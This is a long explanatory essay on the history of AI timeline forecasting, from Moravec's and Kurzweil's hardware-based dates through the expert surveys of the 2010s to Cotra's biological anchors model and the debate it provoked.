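Raising Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power a thousandfold delays the forecast date by ten, fifteen or twenty years, depending on how quickly computer power doubles. Lengthening the doubling time from twelve months to eighteen delays the date by thirteen years, even if the brain estimate is exactly right.

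The trend behind these dates was Moore's law, in its loose sense of steady exponential growth in the computing power that a given sum buys. (Strictly, the law concerns the number of components on a chip.) Moravec knew that engineers kept predicting its end. They did so in the mid-1970s, when the details on chips were approaching three micrometres, but progress then sped up. When similar articles appeared in 1996, he expected the same outcome, and he was largely right. The speed at which a processor carries out one instruction after another stalled in 2004, as MIRI, a Californian institute that studies advanced AI, points out. But manufacturers put more processors side by side, and computations per dollar kept growing. Manufacturers also treated the expected pace as a target, which helped to sustain it.

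Kurzweil went further and argued that the growth rate itself was increasing. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each computing technology reaches its limits and a new one replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, describes the result as "perfectly smooth" growth through two world wars and the Great Depression. The engineer Dan Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, thinks Kurzweil got the acceleration by fitting a curve to the history of chips plus one much older point, which bent the curve upwards. In Luu's view, Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and not at the engineering that produced it. Luu recalls that undergraduate courses at the time already taught that the recent burst of speed was temporary.

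### The hardware came first

Computing power grew faster than Moravec had forecast in 1988. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, several years earlier than he had forecast for a supercomputer and at a lower cost. By the end of 2009 a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10 trillion operations a second on suitable arithmetic, roughly two decades earlier than he had forecast for a personal computer. Neither machine could do more than a tiny part of what a person can. Moravec's higher 1998 estimate of the computing power needed to match a person may have been closer to the truth, but a faster computer would not have helped much, because nobody knew what program to run on it.

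He had a reason to think that programs would follow. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machine available to a typical AI project stayed at about a million instructions a second, because laboratories went from using a few of the largest computers in the world to using many cheap ones. He therefore argued that AI had barely been tried. After 1990 the power available to each project doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions a second by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

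The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in a commentary on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked whether, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. The question is a good one because computers and programs both improved over the eight years, so the record cannot show how much of the progress came from the computers and how much from ideas. The following decades provided more support for Moravec's view. The neural networks behind today's language models became useful only when researchers could train them on far more powerful machines, though they also needed new designs and very large amounts of text.

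Moravec partly foresaw this. In the exchange with Hanson, he said that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. In the 1998 paper, he expected factories to train programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the results into millions of robots. AI companies now work in much the same way. But he based his date on the computing needed to run a mind and added nothing for the computing needed to train one, which forecasters in the 2020s treated as more important.

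### Vinge's range and Legg's curve

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when intelligence greater than ours takes over technological progress and people can no longer predict what follows. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, based the timing largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Because a fellow writer had teased AI enthusiasts for always putting the event thirty years ahead, Vinge named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

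Vinge did not say how surprised he would be, so the range has no probability attached. He expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also described a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people believed, which would make the computers of 1992 as much as ten billion times too slow. By the formula above, closing that gap would take only fifty years at eighteen months per doubling. But Vinge thought that in this case people would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. In the paper's abstract, he left out these qualifications and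 wrote that "within thirty years" we will have the means to create superhuman intelligence.

Computations per dollar did not level off. In notes for a talk titled *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the same range, which now has four years left. He called the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave the best-specified forecast of the period. For about ten years he had been predicting that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he stated his uncertainty, giving a mode of 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He later described the curve as log-normal, meaning that it rises quickly to a peak and falls slowly, which makes the mean later than the mode. He also attached the condition that "nothing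 crazy happens like a nuclear war".

Legg had watched supercomputers improve for decades, and he concluded that computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He was encouraged by evidence that the brain learns from rewards in a way that resembles a known machine learning method, and he guessed that neural networks and related models could do the job of the cortex within ten years. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI forecasts, objected that 90% was a high probability to assign to eighteen years when other experts disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave similar dates, but admitted that he had probably picked them selectively.

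The objection was fair, and Legg's own answers suggest that he was less sure than his curve implied. A log-normal curve with his mode and mean, starting at the end of 2009, gives a 50% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance by about 2036. But when the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed him in 2011, Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His 50% year was only one year later than the curve's, but his 90% year was about fourteen years later. At the end of 2011 he nevertheless wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged.

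The middle of Legg's forecast has hardly moved since, either. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now sees a 50% chance that an agent able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which he calls "minimal AGI", will exist by 2028. He expects AGI that covers the whole range of human thought three to six years later, still within the range he published in 2009.

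### Kurzweil's dates and his scores

Kurzweil set out his two famous dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), according to the encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity*. He expected a computer costing about $6,000 in today's money to match the brain's computing power by 2019. On the table's starting figures, that would have required power to double about every eleven months for 29 years. He expected scientists to spend the ten years after 2019 scanning the brain and copying its methods into software.

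No computer as fast as Kurzweil had predicted was on sale for home use by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* compares his figure with an Apple computer that cost more than $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion operations a second, which was nearly two thousand times too slow. The comparison is harsh, since Legg had described a PC almost as fast as the Apple a decade earlier, but no home computer of 2019 came near Kurzweil's figure.

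Kurzweil has defended his dates by pointing to his record. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in enough detail for its predictions to be scored. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who led the study of famous AI predictions, divided the same book into 172 statements, and volunteers he recruited rated each one on a five-point scale from true to false. He repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as percentages.

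| Year predicted | Who judged | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% (and 12% partly correct) |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap for 2009 comes from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted iPods clipped to blouses as examples. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as computers. His "essentially correct" group includes things he thought were still a few years away, which he justified by saying that his predictions were for decades, not single years. This is a reasonable way to judge whether someone saw the direction of technology,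 but it is less reasonable when the person is asking readers to trust a particular year.

The results also depend on how the predictions were counted. One volunteer marked Kurzweil wrong for predicting that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but right for predicting in the next statement that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He therefore earned a point for predicting no change. Elsewhere, a single mistake, such as expecting people to wear displays that project images into their eyes, made several later statements false as well. The volunteers may also have been unaware of some new products. Armstrong still thought the results respectable for such specific predictions, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

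Luu reached a much lower figure, 7%, by checking a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. He chose that list because Peter Diamandis had cited it in an article that repeated the claim of 86%. Diamandis presented the 147 predictions as those Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, but they were only the predictions for 2009 from a single book. The article's headline said that the singularity would happen by 2029, sixteen years before Kurzweil's own date. Diamandis was not a neutral judge, because he and Kurzweil had founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* observes that such ventures depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

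The scores don't help much in judging the date of 2029. Many of the failed predictions for 2019 concerned virtual reality, including all five that every volunteer who rated them marked as false, and Kurzweil's software predictions seem to have done better than those about hardware and biology. As of December 2026, the 2029 prediction has three years left. The date used to look extreme, but it now falls between the 2027 that Lifland and colleagues give for AI that can replace a company's research staff and the 2042 of the latest survey of AI researchers. Kurzweil expected scans of the brain to help produce such AI, but they had little to do with the leading systems of 2026, which engineers built by training neural networks on human writing and other data.

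### A small circle of forecasters

Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg arrived at similar dates, but their forecasts were not all independent. Vinge relied on Moravec's estimates in 1993 and again in 2010, when he told his audience that hardware was still improving as Moravec had predicted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then a young transhumanist (someone who hopes to improve human abilities through technology), used the same method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. In March of that year, in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Bostrom, 1998), he told a mailing list that Moravec's new paper had appeared in the first issue of the Journal of Transhumanism. Hanson was already debating the paper with Moravec that day.

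Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 forecasts in his collection to a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat in the 1990s, or regularly corresponded with people who did. Another 23 come from Kruel's interviews, most of which appeared on LessWrong, a website that grew out of the same circle. Many of these forecasters had read the same few papers and discussed them with one another, though a graph of their forecasts can look like a broad survey of expert opinion. Contractors for MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the group of futurists, collected the forecasts. Muehlhauser suspects that contractors with friends in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of dates.

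## 2011 to 2019: the first systematic tests of the record

The collection of AI timeline forecasts that Muehlhauser found so narrow was also the first to be studied statistically. For MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

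Stuart Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the 50% year if the forecaster gave one, and the median expert's answer for a poll. When someone had dated only superintelligence, or a machine slightly below human level, he used the date unchanged. Some cases needed a judgement call, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a deadline thirty years away or a range starting now with a midpoint fifteen years away.

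The predicted dates were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common, so many of the forecasts must be wrong by decades, whenever human-level AI comes. But 34 of the 95 placed it 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The share in that range was similar for the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert (34%) and the 33 they counted as non-expert (39%). The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not visibly improved the forecasts, and that recent forecasts probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

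Research on expertise had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect this. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but someone predicting human-level AI has neither advantage. The two researchers recommended breaking the problem into parts and building explicit models. Some forecasters did this, but a surprising number simply reported a feeling.

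Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a job will take if it needs only more work and money, but nobody knows when a new idea will come. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Forecasters who relied on computer power treated AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala objected that these forecasters often failed to show that no new insight was needed. The objection was sound, although grind and insight are not entirely separate, because faster computers also let researchers test more ideas.

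### Forecasts and the forecaster's death

Critics often accuse AI forecasters of expecting the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes of MIT had reportedly plotted public predictions of when people would upload their minds into computers, and found that each date fell around the forecaster's seventieth birthday. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

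Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern for human-level AI. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, older people would expect much shorter waits, but AI Impacts later found practically no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. The law may still hold for uploading, which would be a more direct escape from death than human-level AI.

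### The column that did not mean "expert"

Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she traced the comparison to a column about how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. This label was applied to 62 forecasts, the same as the number of supposed experts.

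AI researchers who gave an argument could therefore count as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on a mistake, but Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated it in their 2014 study of famous predictions.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's actual field.

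| Forecaster | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts look different, so the data do not support the claim that experts and non-experts make the same forecasts. The preference for dates about twenty years away remains after the correction because it does not depend on who counts as an expert. It is strongest among futurists and people trying to build AGI.

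*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, removing survey results, duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years and entries that were not about general AI. After a few additions, the collection held 65 forecasts. The group also replaced Armstrong's midpoints with the first year by which each person implied that AI would more likely than not exist. Midpoints can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although people probably mean much the same by both. The new measure can instead make forecasts look too late, since a person who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 counts as forecasting 3000. The median was 2037 on the new measure and 2030 on Armstrong's.

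Cleaning the data could not make the sample more varied. About 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurist circle and 23 from Kruel's interviews. If one circle of friends habitually said "twenty years", it would look in this collection like a habit of forecasters in general. Muehlhauser also found forecasts that the collection had missed, and he often found that second-hand accounts differed from the originals. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the dates.

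### Who volunteers a date

Most people in the collection chose to publish a forecast, and those who expect AI soon have more reason to do so, because a book about AI arriving in ten years is more exciting than one about AI arriving in two hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a less obvious problem, which is that a forecast can be left out if it only says when AI will not have arrived. Its example is a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor about whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" gives no date of arrival.

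To measure the bias, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with forecasts that similar people had volunteered. The survey median was later than the volunteered forecasts in three cases, by 23, 11 and 7 years. It was two years earlier in a fourth case and within their range in the other three. AI Impacts put the bias at less than a decade. The comparison was rough, and it included Kruel's interviews among both the surveys and the volunteered forecasts.

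Another possible bias, which surveys do not remove, is that optimists are more likely to enter the field. In forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, but these medians came from only 13 and 16 people respectively. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats most of the gap as probable bias, but notes that AGI researchers might know more about the subject. The second explanation looks more plausible now, because AI researchers in general have since moved their dates much closer. Adding two decades to the AGI researchers' dates to correct for optimism would have moved them away from where expert opinion was heading.

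### The surveys of the 2010s

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied (31%). They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 |
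| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 |

Attendees of the AGI conferences gave more than two-fifths of the replies, which skewed the overall date towards those expected by the most optimistic group. Müller and Bostrom also left out people who answered "never", who made up 4% of respondents for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question. Some sceptics refused to take part, including Hubert Dreyfus, who replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check whether such refusals mattered, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded. They got three more replies, which gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates but were far too few to rule it out.

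The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, avoided relying on people who attend AGI conferences. The team invited all 1,634 authors at two leading machine learning conferences of 2015, without mentioning the subject, and 352 replied (21%). They gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That is 21 years later than the date from Müller and Bostrom's survey, but it does not show that experts had become more pessimistic, because the team had asked different people about a harder event, in which machines can do every task and not just most professions.

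Two more surveys followed before the end of the decade. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted 2,652 authors, mostly in autumn 2019. They received 524 responses (20%), of which 296 contained usable forecasts.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
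|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of the tasks that people are paid to do | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of those tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |

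Respondents to the 2018 survey expected the last nine percentage points of human work to take as long to automate as everything before them. Part of the difference between surveys that ask about "most" work and surveys that ask about "all" of it may therefore come from a few tasks that are hard to automate, rather than from disagreement about how fast AI is improving. But definitions cannot explain all of the difference, because the 2018 and 2019 surveys both set a threshold of about 90% and their forecast dates are still 17 years apart.

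Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, and could match the answers of 49 people who received the same question in the same format both times. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but it showed no sign that three years of progress had brought the date closer. Over the same period, Zhang and colleagues calculated, researchers' date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Language models were improving quickly, and researchers seem to have taken this as evidence about AI's ability to write rather than about AI in general.

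### Changing the question

The format of the question mattered as well as the definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a regression in which 2016 respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years predicted waits about 29% shorter than those who were given years and asked for probabilities. In 2019 the difference was 57%. Answers in both formats are points on the same probability curve, so a respondent with a settled forecast would answer both consistently. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast before the survey.

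The 2016 respondents' answers about jobs were also inconsistent. They expected machines to do every task within 45 years, but when the team asked about particular occupations, they put the automation of AI researchers 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had gone to university. AI research is one of those tasks, so the answers cannot all be right. The respondents also knew this job better than any other on the list.

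Forecasts also differed greatly depending on where respondents came from. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had done so in North America expected it in 74. Yet both groups expected machines to be able to drive trucks in about ten years, and their forecasts were less than six months apart. They disagreed mostly about the distant future, where they had the least evidence to check their forecasts against.

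The economist Robin Hanson instead asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At a steady 10% every twenty years, getting all the way to human level would take two centuries. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists this result beside surveys with median forecasts between 2035 and 2050. Hanson's question is attractive because experts know more about the past than the future, but the calculation assumes that progress will not speed up. The 2016 survey included similar questions, and a first look at the answers did not show such long waits.

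### Has AI always been twenty years away?

Many people conclude from the failed forecasts that a new forecast of twenty years will be wrong too, because experts have been saying for decades that AI is twenty years away and have always been wrong.

Dates about twenty years ahead are common among people who volunteer forecasts, but researchers surveyed on the question have often expected much longer waits. Michie's respondents in 1972 had a median of about fifty years. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of those who voted said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. The wait in the AI Impacts survey was 45 years in 2016 and did not fall below twenty until the December 2024 round. Some individual forecasters have also not kept postponing their dates.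 Legg's 50% year was 17 years away in 2011 and is now two years away.

Armstrong and Sotala made a more careful version of the argument when they pointed out that the failed forecasts resembled the whole collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not show that new forecasts are like the old ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. Because short forecasts fail first, the failed forecasts should have shorter timelines on average than the whole collection if forecasting habits never change. If the timelines are similar,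 the habits have probably changed.

AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for AI. This is a mild reason to suspect that forecasters were not learning much from events. The six forecasts from before 1980 all predicted waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The founders were therefore unusually optimistic, even for a collection that over-represents optimists.

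A forecaster who says "twenty years" every year is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not already arrived. The median wait is then twenty years, and it is still twenty years after each year in which nothing happens. Someone who knew these odds in 1960 would have had a one in eight chance of repeating the forecast until 2020 without seeing AI arrive. That would be bad luck, but it would not prove the odds wrong. The example is simplified, since the real chance has surely changed as computers and programs have improved.

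A list of failed forecasts can't show how close a technology is. Until the technology arrives, every forecast of its arrival that has come due has failed, whether it is a year away or impossible. The failures do count against the reasoning behind them, such as the founders' leap from simple programs to general intelligence, and a new forecast that relies on the same kind of leap deserves the same distrust. A forecast based on a measured trend needs to be tested separately, by checking whether the trend has continued and whether it has produced the abilities people expected from it.

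Armstrong and Sotala advised dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline. Greater uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, though people usually take such advice as a reason to expect AI later. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected some advances too early and others too late. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but in 2023 AI Impacts was still asking when this would happen. They gave a median date of about 2059 for machines that routinely prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals and think of the theorems themselves. By 2026 AI was already proving theorems of that standard, though mostly ones that people had proposed.

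## 2020 to 2023: forecasts from the computing power used in training

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing power needed to train a mind, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run one. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), uses the kind of explicit model that Armstrong and Sotala had recommended eight years earlier. It runs to more than 200 pages and gives a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI (TAI).

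Cotra's model has four inputs: the computing power needed to train a transformative AI system with 2020 algorithms, and the rates at which algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper and training budgets grow. She spent most of her effort on the first input.

### Six guesses at the cost of training

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked for comparable quantities in biology, which she called anchors. Three of the six anchors start from the brain, which she estimated performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many. At the ratio of operations to parameters typical of existing neural networks, that implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra used measurements from existing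 systems to estimate how many.

The computing power needed for training also depends on how long each example lasts. Cotra's "effective horizon" is roughly how long a model must work on a task, at human speed, before feedback shows whether it did well. (Later evaluations use "time horizon" differently, for the length of the tasks that a finished system can complete.) Predicting the next word takes about a second, but it might take months to tell whether a model has become better at learning a new profession. Training requires roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon, so a horizon of nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, requires about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and treated short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors.

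| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about a thousand times the computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸, after an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, typical horizon of 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
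| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, typical horizon of nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, typical horizon of a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more | | 10% |

The evolution figure shows how rough the estimates are. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations a second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ operations in total.

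Cotra also chose the weights by judgement. She regarded the long horizon as a conservative default, because it allows for no shortcuts, and thought it 80% likely that this much compute or less would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because researchers had several ways to shorten the training examples. For instance, they could reward a model immediately for actions that tend to lead to good results later, or train it on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%. If it were right, training a transformative model would probably have cost between $30 million and $1 billion, and she thought some company would already have done it.

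### From a requirement to a date

Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. She estimated that the most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, until the improvements reached a limit.

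Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as many operations as before and gets three times as much from each, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Under Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, effective compute multiplies by about 2.5 each year, combining yearly gains of about 1.32 times from cheaper computing, 1.41 times from larger budgets and 1.32 times from better algorithms.

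For each year, the model compares the computing power that the largest budget can buy with a distribution of possible requirements. If the budget covers 30% of that distribution, the model gives a 30% chance that someone could train a transformative AI by then. It puts the chance at about 5% in 2028, 11% in 2032 and 50% in 2052. Cotra thought that obstacles the model left out, such as regulation or unreliable systems, roughly cancelled out the chance of someone finding a cheaper route, and she rounded the median to 2050. She considered any median from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

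A simplified version of the calculation starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, which took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. It assumes that a transformative model needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the medium-horizon figure, which has 35% of Cotra's weight on each side of it. The gap is about 11.5 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 2.5 times a year covers 0.4 orders of magnitude, so closing the gap takes 11.5 ÷ 0.4, or about 29 years, which gives a date of 2049. This is close to Cotra's own median partly by luck, because growth in the full model is faster than 2.5 times a year before 2025 and slower once budgets and algorithms approach their limits.

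The table repeats the calculation with other requirements and growth rates. The middle rate is based on Cotra's figures for prices and budgets, but with algorithms improving threefold a year. The fastest rate comes from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) by the essayist Scott Alexander, who used estimates by Epoch AI.

| FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Growth of 2.5 times a year | 5.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
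|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime) | 2033 | 2027 | 2025 |
| 10³¹ (short horizon) | 2040 | 2031 | 2028 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 2049 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 2058 | 2040 | 2035 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2065 | 2044 | 2037 |

Making the requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by seven or eight years at the slowest growth rate and by three at the fastest. Going from the slowest rate to the fastest brings the medium-horizon date forward by eighteen years. As with the brain-hardware forecasts before 2010, the growth rates deserved at least as much study as the requirement.

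### Whether biology limits the answer

Cotra announced the report on LessWrong in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). She warned that it might contain errors and asked people not to share it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphs on social media. It still seems to have become an important anchor for many people's own views, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*.

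Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in an essay, calling biological estimates "the trick that never works". Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, retells the argument as a dialogue. Yudkowsky argued mainly that evolution and AI researchers work so differently that the computing power one used is no guide to how much the other will need. He thought the brain's computing power would be informative only if engineers happened to find algorithms about as efficient as the brain's, and he saw no particular reason to expect that.

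In Alexander's retelling, Open Philanthropy answers that the model already includes algorithmic progress and isn't very sensitive to it. That may be true of small changes, but in the simplified calculation, raising the yearly gain from a factor of 1.32 to a factor of 3 makes the date fourteen years earlier. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, his character distinguishes steady progress from a shift to a new kind of algorithm, which could make the old trend irrelevant. He also predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate putting AGI thirty years away.

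Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will develop transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful. He argued that if a crude and expensive method would work with a certain amount of compute, then AI is likely to exist by the time that amount is affordable, and a cleverer method would only bring it sooner. This argument does not require researchers to build AI the way evolution built brains.

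The weak point of this defence is its claim that the crude method would work. Jennifer Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review*, argued that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a set, as much compute as evolution used would not guarantee finding a general intelligence. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* adds that the report's estimate of the compute evolution used may be far too low.

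If Karnofsky is right, the anchors mostly show how much compute would be enough, and the forecast is more likely to be too late than too early. Someone who hears only "2050" will not know that. But readers were not wholly to blame for missing it, because Cotra presented 2050 as her median, not as an outer limit.

### When AI speeds up AI research

By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She wrote that the changes came largely from further thought and conversation rather than from events. According to a 2023 essay by Alexander, she was partly influenced by a new model from her colleague Tom Davidson, so her new date and Davidson's are not independent.

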